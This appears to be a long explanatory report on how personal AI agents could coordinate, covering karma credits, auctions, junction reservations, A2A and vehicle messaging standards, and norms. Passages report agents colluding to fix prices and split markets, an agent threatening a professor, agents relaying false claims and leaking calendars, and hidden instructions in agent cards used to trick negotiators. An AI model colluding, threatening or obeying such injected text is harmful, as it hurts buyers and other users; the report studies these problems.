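| Meeting | Goes first (in a hurry) | Waits (not in a hurry) | Priya's credits | Tom's credits | Ingrid's credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | Tom | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 2 | Tom | Ingrid | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | Ingrid | Priya | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Everyone is back to 9 credits, and each person went first when they were in a hurry. If waiting causes 5 units of inconvenience for someone in a hurry and 1 for anyone else, the three meetings caused 3 units in total. Coin tosses would have caused 9 on average.

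Real encounters won't balance so neatly, so an agent has to save credits. If Priya's agent spends all 9 on an unimportant trip, it can't outbid anyone when she is late for a flight.

Censi and colleagues computed how self-interested agents would bid, then simulated 200 of them meeting at random over 1,000 periods. When agents valued the next encounter about 85% as much as the current one, the average burden of waiting was very close to that under a central controller given everyone's urgency, and it was spread about as evenly. Agents that ignored the future bid everything they had whenever their users were in a hurry. Those users did much worse, though still better than with random choices.

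When Elokda and colleagues made emergencies rare but severe in their 2022 simulations, patient agents again came close to the best possible result. They also tested a version in which winners paid into a common pot that the system shared among everyone. This worked better for impatient agents because fewer of them ran out of credits, but it requires someone to collect and distribute the payments.

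When patient and impatient agents shared a system, the patient ones built up larger balances and went first somewhat more often. Elokda and colleagues suggest that impatience can also stand for a lack of strategic skill. Someone with a weaker personal agent might therefore wait more often than someone with a better one, even though neither can buy credits. A small tax that rose steeply with an agent's balance, with the proceeds shared equally, evened out the difference between patient and impatient agents.

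The same approach can handle more than two users at a time. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a version in which the highest bidders fill the available places and each give up karma equal to the lowest winning bid.

### When people do the bidding

Karma has also been tested with people. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, recruited 400 people online and put them in 20 groups of 20. In each of 50 rounds, the software paired participants at random and privately showed each one how urgent their need was. The higher bidder won points equal to their urgency, and the winners' payments went back to the whole group. In half the groups, urgency was equally likely to be 1 or 5. In the others, it was usually 1 but 9 a quarter of the time.

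Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more than expected from random allocation. About 90% of participants were better off, and most of the rest had stopped playing. But the gains were small, averaging about 5% in the first set of groups and 9.5% in the second. Always choosing the more urgent person would have produced gains of about 33% and 50%, respectively.

The participants' main mistake was bidding too much when their need was not urgent. Those whose bids were on average within one credit of the theoretical best got nearly the full gain, so an agent that bids well could help its user a great deal. But it would need to know how urgent each trip is. Otherwise it would do no better than the least successful participants, who bid about the same whether or not their need was urgent.

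The closest large-scale use of karma may be in American food banks, which bid for donated food with credits called shares. The food banks get the spent shares back at the end of each day.

Inside Google, software already bids with credits for thousands of people a day. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's teams share chips for training AI models. Employees queue their jobs and can set a maximum price, and an automated bidder places the bids. About once a minute, the system sets a price for each type of chip at which demand matches supply.

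In this market, jobs occupied 93% of the chips of one popular type, compared with 75% in a conventional pool of similar size. Jobs that the company had prioritised occupied about 87% of the chips in the market and 42% in the conventional pool. The two pools may have differed in other ways, so the market may not explain the whole gap. A team may bid only what it could afford to keep paying for two hours, a rule meant to keep prices steady and prevent abuse.

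Google also decides how much total buying power each business unit has, so a unit that issues more credits to its teams only makes each credit worth less. People who use personal agents have no common employer to decide how much each of them deserves, and equal shares are not obviously fair to someone who drives for a living.

### When someone already owns the slot

In the second-price auction, the junction's operator has no use for the slot, so it has no private valuation to hide. If Tom already owned the slot, his agent would have the same reason to overstate its value as Nadia's agent had with her bike.

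Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* that the limit on bargaining over the bike also applies when credits replace money. With money, an outside subsidy could make honesty worthwhile. A credit system could create new credits for the same purpose, but this would reduce the buying power of everyone outside the trade.

Kim and colleagues study airports, where airlines hold landing slots and bad weather can reduce capacity. If capacity falls from 52 landings an hour to 39, an airline with four slots keeps a claim to three. An airline that wants more than its reduced share spends credits, and one that accepts less receives them.

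The simulation covered a day at San Francisco International Airport with 591 arrivals. When the cut in capacity was mild, trading reduced the cost of delays by 41% to 64% compared with the current method, depending on how the airlines' starting credits were set. When the cut was severe, total costs fell by 7% to 18%. The largest saving in that case came from giving every airline the same number of credits, but it meant cancelling 51 flights instead of 30.

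The simulation counted only the price of the passengers' tickets as the cost of a cancellation. Passengers did not bid, so their other losses from a cancelled flight didn't affect who got the slots. A personal agent's bid for a junction slot would likewise leave out the effect on a pedestrian waiting to cross.

### Calling ahead to the junction

A bid can settle which car goes first, but the cars still need to know exactly when to enter the junction. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) presents a system in which no car may enter without a reservation. As a car approaches, its agent sends the junction's computer its arrival time, speed, size, and ability to brake and accelerate. The computer divides the junction into a grid and simulates the car's path across it. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moments, the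 computer confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the agent has to try again.

In simulations, this cut delays to as little as about a hundredth of those at traffic lights. At a junction with three lanes in each direction, the average delay never exceeded about a third of a second. Cars could pass through gaps far too small for human drivers.

The basic system serves cars in the order they ask, so it needs no money and gives the rich no advantage. But it also ignores urgency, except that emergency vehicles such as ambulances can ask for priority. Dresner and Stone note that the system would need a safeguard, such as a secret key, to stop ordinary cars from claiming to be ambulances. The junction would also have to limit each car to one reservation, or agents could hold several and use whichever suited them, as Ana's and Ben's agents did with restaurant tables.

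Human drivers can't make these reservations, so they would wait at the junction forever. Dresner and Stone therefore added ordinary traffic lights for people, while automated cars with reservations could also cross on red. When half the drivers were human, the humans waited no longer than at a normal junction. When only 5% were human, a different pattern of lights greatly reduced the average delay, but human drivers waited longer than at normal lights unless traffic was heavy. A pedestrian would need something like a button that reserves the crossing.

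A toll is easier on people without agents, since anyone can read a posted price and decide whether to pay it.

### Somebody has to run it

Every one of these rules needs an operator, and it works only if agents can't easily get what they want some other way.

| Rule | Who could run it | How an agent could go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Toll | The road's owner | Take free residential streets |
| Slot auction | The junction's operator | Drive on after losing |
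| Points for meetings | An employer or university | Settle the time privately beforehand |
| Karma | Whoever keeps the accounts | Open a second account, or pay another user cash to bid low |
| Reservations | The junction's operator | Enter without one, or pose as an ambulance |

Cash payments would be especially damaging to karma, because they would bring back the advantage of wealth that the credits were meant to remove.

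Censi and colleagues point out that karma accounts could run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, so that two cars could settle a bid without a third party overseeing it or keeping the accounts. But the record would not show whether two accounts belonged to the same person, and it could not stop a car that lost the bid from driving into the junction anyway.

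## Communication standards between agents

A car's agent can reserve a slot at a junction only if the junction's computer can interpret its request. A standard is a published specification of how agents identify themselves, exchange messages or carry out a joint action. Standards address communication failures, which are only some of the failures among personal agents.

### What a standard can settle

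When Rita's agent writes to Robert's about dinner, a standard can let his agent check that the message came from hers. It can specify where the time goes in the message and which time zone applies. It can require agents to number their messages, so both know whether an acceptance came before or after a change of plan. It can also define when a booking is final, for example once both agents have confirmed the same restaurant and time. A rule like that would have helped the teaching assistants whose agents recorded different times for one meeting.

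Better communication does not resolve opposed interests. Ana's and Ben's agents would each hold three tables even if they understood each other perfectly. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which badly hurt their scores.

A standard can't guarantee that messages are true either. The models that Chugh and colleagues tested refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false information when a dishonest user presented it as fact. A signature on such a message would show who sent it, not whether it was true. A standard could require evidence for some claims, such as a booking confirmation, but no similar evidence exists for Omar's highest price for the bike.

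Agents may also fail to use what they know even when they can communicate. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

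### Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a widely supported standard for messages between AI agents. Google released it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it standardises four things:

- An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
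- A task is a piece of work with its own number and a current state.
- A message can contain text, files, links or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produces.

If Nadia's agent wants a courier company's agent to deliver the bike, it reads the company's card and sends a message. It usually gets a task number back, and the task moves through states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". Two states pause the work, one because the courier's agent needs more information and the other because it needs a login or someone's approval. Nadia's agent can pass such a request to her. This gives agents a standard way to ask for permission, but it doesn't specify which decisions need it.

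Neither agent sees the other's memory, model or plans, so Nadia's other business stays private. But A2A is designed for delegating work, which suits hiring a courier better than agreeing on a restaurant. Rita's and Robert's agents could exchange proposals as ordinary messages, but they would have to agree between themselves on what counts as a binding acceptance. Chugh and colleagues add that A2A supports only one-to-one messages, so an agent arranging a staff meeting has to write to each assistant separately.

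Ghumare lists other gaps. A2A has no standard directory of agents. It doesn't define what the skills on a card mean, so an agent has to judge from a short description whether another can do the job. Payment needs a separate protocol, which Google Cloud and PayPal are working on.

Agents can sign their cards, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes this as a way to verify identity. According to Ghumare, though, a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, and the reader still has to decide whether to trust that owner. Checking matters because a fraudster can copy a trusted card and change only the address where work should go. A card can also carry hidden instructions for the model that reads it, much like the message Inject+Voss used to trick other negotiators.

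More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Companies use it in supply chains and finance, and Huawei uses it to connect Celia, its phone assistant, with agents inside apps. Most of these uses connect a company's systems with one another, or one person's assistant with a company's software. The number of supporters is little indication of how often two private people's agents use A2A to deal with each other.

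### Cars that ask for a gap

Vehicle standards cover how to agree on a joint action in much more detail. *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE, defines messages that let vehicles share and coordinate their manoeuvres. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) is a study by the European standards body ETSI to prepare for its own version. It uses four classes of cooperation that SAE had defined.

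| Class | What the sender communicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Its present state, or a hazard | A car has broken down in this lane |
| Intent-sharing | What it plans to do | A car is about to change lanes |
| Agreement-seeking | A request or offer that others can refuse | A car asks for a gap so that it can merge |
| Prescriptive | An instruction backed by special permission | An ambulance needs a clear path |

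In the agreement-seeking class, a car requests to merge by sending its proposed path. The other cars can accept, refuse or propose a different path. A car can also start the exchange by offering to make room. The manoeuvre begins only when every connected car that must take part has agreed. A car can accept with an explicit reply or by changing the planned path it broadcasts. Several cars may need a few rounds of counter-proposals, which ETSI expects could produce the best paths for everyone but makes the exchange more complex.

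Maya's and Leo's agents could use these messages to settle who crosses the narrow bridge first. But the format gives neither agent a reason to yield, and an agent that refused every request would still be using it correctly. The cars also need precise positioning, because a car that misidentifies its lane can agree to a manoeuvre that makes no sense.

Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu (2026), in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, tested the European messages on a proving ground. A neighbouring car sent a message that it intended to cut in, and their automated prototype slowed down to make room. They describe the ETSI standard as still in progress. The test shows that two cars can agree quickly enough when one gives way, but it did not include a case where both tried to go first.

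Centro's *How two million Volkswagens 'see' hazards before we do* (2026) describes Car2X, a simpler system that Volkswagen has already put on public roads. Car2X warns other vehicles of hazards up to 800 metres away, using an open standard available to any manufacturer. In Germany, 1,000 roadwork trailers also send these messages, and Austria has roadside units across its motorway network. In the American equivalent, each vehicle frequently broadcasts its position, speed and heading, and the receiving vehicle decides whether to warn its driver or take control, according to slides from ScooterLab (2026).

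Car2X messages are anonymous, which protects drivers' privacy. Anonymity does little harm in traffic jam warnings, since the sender rarely gains by making one up. It would be a bigger problem if cars used these messages to make agreements, because a driver couldn't tell whether the car requesting a gap had broken an agreement the day before.

### Official work on standards for AI agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST will help industry develop standards and represent US interests in international bodies, support open-source protocols, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity.

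NIST asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on agents' identity and authorisation by April 2. It planned to begin meetings with particular industries in April and promised research and guidelines in the months after that. The initiative began as a programme for developing standards, so it set no technical rules for agents at launch.

The announcement mostly covers topics that standards can help with, such as proving who an agent acts for and connecting products from different companies. It does not discuss what agents should do when their users want different things. SAE and ETSI could be more specific because they dealt with a few physical manoeuvres, whereas a personal agent might arrange anything from a dinner to a house sale.

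### Five layers around an agent

Chugh and colleagues propose a fuller design, which they call a social harness. This five-layer software would manage an agent's dealings with other users' agents.

| Layer | What it would do | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sign each message and link the agent to a known user | Impostors, and one user posing as several |
| Ordered group communication | Settle who speaks next and give everyone the same order of messages | Replies that cross |
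| Personal filters | Check a message's format, its sender's authority and any attempt at pressure | False claims and threats |
| Shared task rules | Specify who may speak, how many acceptances are enough and when to stop | Stalling and endless acknowledgements |
| Institutions | Examine records afterwards and impose consequences | Deception and collusion that no single agent can detect |

The identity layer could stop the delivery firm from posing as two bidders, provided one person can't easily obtain several identities. IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* describes a proposal for trusted intermediaries to certify that each agent belongs to a person while protecting that person's privacy. The certification would work somewhat like a SIM card.

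The second layer deals with problems like the one in which Alice, Bob and Cara kept changing days to suit one another. Bob's agent would start writing only after the group had agreed that it was Bob's turn. Putting the messages in order after they are written would be too late, because an agent may already have moved a calendar entry while writing its reply. The system would also have to guarantee every agent a turn, or a dishonest agent could keep the others from speaking.

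A personal filter would use a separate language model session to check each message before the agent acted on it. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, a student's agent threatened to report the professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent cancelled another commitment. A filter could block the threat. It could also flag an announcement that someone else's meeting is cancelled, which a student has no authority to make. But the filter can also make mistakes, because it relies on a language model.

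Shared task rules could, for example, let a staff meeting go ahead once four of five assistants accept, so that one agent that keeps declining can't hold it up. Designers could write the rules formally enough to check in advance that the agents will not get stuck.

Some abuses are visible only to someone who can compare several conversations. In another test, several students' agents each asked when the professor was free on a different weekday, and one person combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's week. Each request looked harmless. The professor's agent revealed free times and the names of events in every run, even when the students' agents failed to assemble the calendar correctly. Chugh and colleagues leave this sort of case to institutions.

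Nobody has tested the whole design. Chugh and colleagues tried only the ordered group chat, which did not stop replies from crossing. They have not measured how much taking turns and filtering every message would slow agents down. It is also unclear who would write the task rules or govern the institutions.

### When joining pays

Even a well-designed standard is of little use to the first person who adopts it. Suppose a standard has a benefit of 10 to each user when everyone has adopted it, and proportionally less when fewer people have. The burden of joining is 3 on the same scale. If a share *s* of the others have joined, a new user's net benefit is 10*s* − 3, which is positive only when *s* is above 30%.

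This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes. If nobody adopts the standard, everyone gets 0, and if everybody adopts it, each user gets 7. If 25% of users adopt it, each of them is half a unit worse off than without the standard and has a reason to drop it. At 35%, each adopter is half a unit better off, and others will want to join.

The threshold is lower if the standard is useful without other users. A car with Car2X can receive warnings from roadwork trailers when no other car nearby has the system. If these warnings are worth 1, joining is worthwhile once 20% of others have joined. If they are worth more than 3, even the first buyer gains.

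Companies can also adopt a standard for their users. Meta could add one to millions of Muse agents in an update, and those users would never have to decide whether it was worth the trouble. A small group can also start by itself, because a standard's value to a user depends on what share of the people they deal with use it. If everyone in Professor Alvarez's department adopted a scheduling standard, they would get most of its value from meetings with one another.

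Standards for actions that need several participants are harder to establish. If a merge works only when two other cars both have the standard, and drivers meet at random, the benefit is 10*s*² and the threshold rises to about 55%. The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so two million Volkswagens would be less than 1%. That is enough for some useful warnings but far too few for routine three-car agreements.

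### Competing standards

Even if everyone adopts a standard, users can gain little when there are two incompatible ones. If half the users have each, everyone gets 5 − 3 = 2 instead of the 7 they would get with a single standard. A 60–40 split can last too, because a user who switched from the smaller standard to the larger would gain 2 but lose another 3 by joining it.

Everyone may agree that a single standard would be better but disagree about which one to adopt. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, which avoided one such contest. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says direct competitors support the protocol because no single company controls it.

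A single standard can still split into incompatible versions. The first stable version of A2A changed the message format, and software written for the previous version could no longer read it. An agent can offer both versions on its card, but supporting both takes its developer extra work. Agents that run on language models can also use plain English in an email, which makes incompatible formats less of an obstacle but brings back the problems with order and identity.

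Cars have no such fallback, and changing a radio is harder than updating software. Volkswagen made a short-range radio standard in its 2020 Golf. Microwave Journal's *The challenges and opportunities with implementing V2X* reported that other European carmakers held back, waiting for a clear decision on radio frequencies and on how much the system would count in safety ratings. In May 2026, TechInsights' *Recent Government Proposals and Requirements Highlight Challenges to V2X Adoption* found that conflicting policies were still slowing adoption. The EU favours continuity with existing systems, while India favours a cheaper approach based on mobile networks. Waiting makes sense for each carmaker, but none gets near the threshold while they all wait.

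### Streets where most people have no agent

ETSI expects vehicles with very different abilities to share the road for a long time. Connected cars will therefore have to combine the messages they receive with what their own sensors detect, as Jansen's personal mobility agents would. An agreement between two cars to open a gap is little use if a third car that never received the messages drives into the gap.

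The European messages do take some account of people without a device. A car that detects a pedestrian can report her position to other cars, including ones that can't see her yet. This makes her safer but gives her no say in what the cars agree to do. The protocol requires agreement only from the cars involved, so they could arrange a smooth merge that closes the gap she was waiting for.

### Price floors by round three

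The main objection to better communication channels between agents is that they make it easier for agents to reach agreements at the expense of people outside them. The researchers whose work IDM describes expect that agents could cooperate for good purposes, such as warning one another about a computer virus, or bad ones, such as fixing prices.

Anthropic tested this with a market in which sellers offer the same product and pay the same wholesale price. If three sellers pay $10 wholesale and all charge $15, and 30 buyers choose the cheapest offer, each seller earns $50 a round. A seller who drops its price to $14.99 gets all 30 buyers and earns $149.70, so undercutting should push the price down to about $10.

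Repetition changes this, because a seller who undercuts today can expect a price war tomorrow. If each round is followed by another with probability *δ*, keeping the price at $15 earns each seller 50/(1 − *δ*) on average. That is more than a seller would earn by undercutting once and making nothing afterward if *δ* is above about 2/3. With eight sellers, *δ* has to be above about 7/8, since each has a smaller share of the market to protect.

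Anthropic put three to eight selling agents in a market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". In the example with three sellers, an agreement to charge $15 would bring them a combined $150 a round, all of it paid by the buyers.

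Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition also produces them. The test is whether prices stay well above the wholesale price. If agents can keep prices high by reading the board, taking away their private messages will not protect buyers, who also need to see the listings.

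The danger is probably greatest in small markets with repeated sales, such as a few landlords on one street. With 100 sellers, the same calculation requires *δ* above 99%, and someone selling a single used bed has no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

Designers could try to block any talk of prices between competing sellers while letting agents discuss times and places, so that Rita's and Robert's agents could arrange dinner. But sellers could still avoid competition by dividing up customers. The agent that warned against a price war offered in the same message to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

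## Norms: what agents are expected to do without being told

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, kept up by habit or by the disapproval of others. Anthropic's selling agents followed an unwritten norm when they matched one another's prices through a public listings board. That norm hurt buyers, but other norms could stop agents from holding three restaurant tables or phoning a courier every minute. Agents can share a norm because designers build it in or because it forms as they deal with one another.

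### Sixteen squares and one direction

Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied the first route in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They define a social law as a rule that forbids certain actions in certain situations. It is useful if every agent that obeys it can still reach its goals, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

In a small version of one of their traffic examples, delivery robots share a yard of 4 × 4 squares, and two robots collide if they enter the same square at the same time. The law requires every robot to move one square at each step along a one-way loop through all 16 squares. Because the robots all move together, they never collide. Each can reach any other square within 15 steps without exchanging messages.

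This safety makes trips longer, with an average of 8 steps between two random squares on the loop, compared with fewer than 3 for a robot alone in the yard. The law also has to allow for everything the robots need to do. For example, a robot that stopped to unload would block the one behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is computationally hard in general, even for a designer who knows all the possible situations and goals.

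A warehouse owner can impose such a law on every robot in the yard, but personal agents come from rival companies, and their designers can't list in advance everything users will ask for.

### Who calls back

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people can coordinate without anyone designing a rule for them. In Oberlin, Ohio, local phone calls used to cut off after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody called. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back.

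Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of acting in a recurring situation. People follow it, expect others to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as others do. When a phone call drops, for example, the convention may be that the caller rings back, though it would also work if the person who received the call did so. Two agents that lose their connection halfway through a booking face the same problem of which one should reconnect.

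A convention of this kind sustains itself because an agent that breaks it hurts its own user. Restraint is harder to sustain because an agent can benefit its user by abandoning it. If every other agent holds one restaurant table, Ana's agent still does better for her by holding three, so the others' habit alone gives it no reason to hold only one.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models form conventions. They put 24 to 200 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. In the main experiment, each agent in a pair chose one of ten names, and both gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and did not know it was in a group. Groups still settled on a single name with all four models tested. They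 settled on some names more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. With enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that name, but the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name the group already used. In a similar experiment with people, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found a threshold of about 25%.

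A simple calculation shows how a minority can change a group's convention. Suppose a large group uses one convention, and each agent follows whichever convention most of its last five partners used. If 10% of agents are committed to a new one, only about 1% of the others will have recently met three or more agents using it, and the change stalls. If 20% are committed, about 6% of the others switch at first. They influence the agents they meet, and eventually everyone switches, as happens whenever more than about one in six agents are committed.

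A company that supplied a fifth of the agents in such a setting could therefore choose a convention for everyone with one software update. This would be harmless for a convention about who calls back, but less so for one that favoured the company's users. A committed minority of considerate agents has no similar power over restaurant bookings, because an agent there can gain by abandoning restraint even when others keep to it.

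### Crossing a street with two keys

Designers can learn a norm from people and build it into agents, rather than write one themselves or wait for one to form. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with a computer game about crossing a street.

One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both could only speed up or slow down. Each started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. If they collided, the pedestrian's player ended the round with −150 and the vehicle's player with −100. The 96 participants played in groups of three, without knowing whether their current opponent was a person or a simple program. The 3,456 rounds between two people lasted about six seconds each.

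Yang and colleagues compared the rounds in which the pair scored well with those in which it scored badly, and found three differences:

- **Predictability:** In good rounds, it was clear early on who would go first.
- **Complementary roles:** One player pushed ahead and the other gave way. In bad rounds, both pushed or both hesitated.
- **Respect for advantage:** The player who was closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, the vehicle went first more often.

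The researchers turned these into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so they first took over for two seconds at 6,924 points in recorded rounds. Without the instructions, three of the five models raised the estimated risk of collision without getting across first more often. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but yielded too much.

For live play, they trained small, fast networks to imitate the decisions DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made under four different prompts. One prompt only described the game. Another told the model to start by working out the other player's intentions, a third put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first, and the last contained the three learned principles. Another 24 people then played 18 rounds against each network, believing they were playing as in the first experiment.

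| Comparison | Combined score of agent and person, with the learned norms |
|---|---|
| Game description only | Nearly 4 times as high |
| Work out the other's intentions | 51% higher |
| Avoid collisions first | 12% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher |

People also averaged 68 points against the agent with the learned norms, more than against any other agent, so it did not succeed by making them do worse.

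The fourfold improvement is less impressive than it looks. A collision leaves the pair with −250 points, so a moderate change in the collision rate can multiply the average score. If a safe crossing earns the pair 130 points, a pair that collides in 27% of rounds averages about 27 points, and one that collides in 5% averages 111. The prompt to avoid collisions, without the learned norms, also achieved roughly 85% of the gain over the plain description. The learned norms contributed by keeping the agent from becoming too timid.

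The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the first group's pay depended on their rank among participants, which gave them a reason to compete harder than most people do at a crossing.

When copies of the same agent played each other, versions without the rule about advantage scored lower, because nothing led one copy to go and the other to wait. Networks trained to imitate people also did worse than the agent with explicit principles. Those trained only on the best human rounds did worse still, apparently because they had never seen a player recover from a bad start.

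Agents that learn norms from behaviour can copy unfair ones. Yang and colleagues told their vehicle agents to be somewhat more assertive and their pedestrian agents to be more cautious, because a collision would be worse for the pedestrian. Real pedestrians do behave cautiously for this reason, but many traffic laws exist to give them priority anyway.

### A hiker stuck in the mud

At a crossing, the obvious question is who goes first, but in most situations an agent first has to recognise which norm applies. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in deep mud. Keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping, and the best answer is to reach dry ground first and help from there.

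The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason for it 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. In a sample of errors, over 70% came from misjudging norms and fewer than a quarter from misreading the picture. The models were relatively good at safety but weak at making their intentions clear to others, which matters when, for example, someone is deciding whether to step into the road.

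The study's design explains part of the gap between models and people. Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without seeing the video, and two people had to agree on each correct answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current products can do. Showing models similar solved examples raised accuracy by about 10%, which suggests some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply.

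### What developers ask for on other people's behalf

The companies that train AI models publish documents describing how they want the models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should only consider. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it need not obey them and may treat hostile ones with suspicion.

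In the used bike example, this would stop Nadia's agent from claiming that she can't accept less than $60 when her limit is $40. The agent could still ask for $60 and keep her limit private, so the two agents could miss a worthwhile sale without either lying.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes considering the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* gives the wording of this value as "Act with care."

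The examples in the new version are more specific. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user wants a $150 airline fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, the model writes a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking. It suggests ramen and mini-golf without saying why.

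Users can now override some of this protection. The Model Spec's rule on controlling and communicating side effects used to rank above users' instructions, but no longer does. thezvi regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise. An agent may still hold three tables for a user who asks, depending on how it interprets "care".

Anthropic generally prefers to develop a model's judgement, while thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action. Judgement suits situations nobody foresaw, such as a courier begging an agent to stop calling. But an agent that follows rules is easier for others to predict, as Anthropic acknowledges, and predictability was a large part of coordinating well in Yang and colleagues' game. An agent might therefore need fixed rules for who goes first and more discretion in deciding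 when it has become a nuisance.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. According to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

Developers also set rules for their customers. A new section of Anthropic's usage policy, in force since November 12, bans all deceptive campaigns, including commercial ones. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), this includes using fake accounts to hide who is behind a message.

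### Advice from law firms

Agents may soon have norms for bargaining. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit, which relayed the story, the company wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and calls the result "negotiating norms". The report relies on two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment.

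Anthropic is considering when an agent should check with its user and how far it should trust the agent on the other side. An agent that trusted everyone would have revealed its negotiating limits to the agent Inject+Voss at MIT, but it would turn down good offers if it trusted no one.

Another idea is a digitally signed document that states what the user wants and which rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to a mandate in French law, under which a representative may act only within the authority the client has granted. Such a document could show Nadia that Omar's agent has permission to buy.

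An agent could also use the document to pressure the other side in bargaining. If Omar's agent can show a signed order never to pay more than $45, Nadia's agent has to accept $45 or lose the sale. The house buyer in Schelling's essay uses the same tactic. The document would be safer if it proved whom the agent represents and which rules of conduct bind it, but left out the price limit.

Human representatives also face tests and duties. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Project Swap's agents might have struggled with that test, since they often misjudged their users' taste in books. But these duties mostly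 protect clients, so the rules on honesty and fairness would have to protect everyone else.

### Considerate cars for other people to buy

A considerate agent may lose customers to a pushy one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) documents an extreme version of this. It reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States about crashes in which a self-driving car could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passengers. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

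Respondents liked the idea of other people buying cars programmed to minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers above all else. They also disliked the idea of the government requiring such cars, and were only about a third as likely to say they would buy a car under such a rule as without one. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation could therefore increase deaths overall if it put people off cars that were safer than human drivers.

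These were answers to hypothetical questions about dying, and being considerate usually requires a user to give up far less. In Project Swap, ruthless instructions gained users far less than a stronger model did, so a company could easily offset what its users lose to considerate agents by making its product slightly better. In the MIT competition, warm agents reached more deals, so politeness sometimes leaves users no worse off.

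The pressure to be pushy is strongest where pushiness works and the people it harms can't take their business elsewhere. Examples include holding three restaurant tables and getting a fee waived with a fake excuse. Some customers would welcome the fake excuse, since participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments preferred agents with a record of dishonesty.

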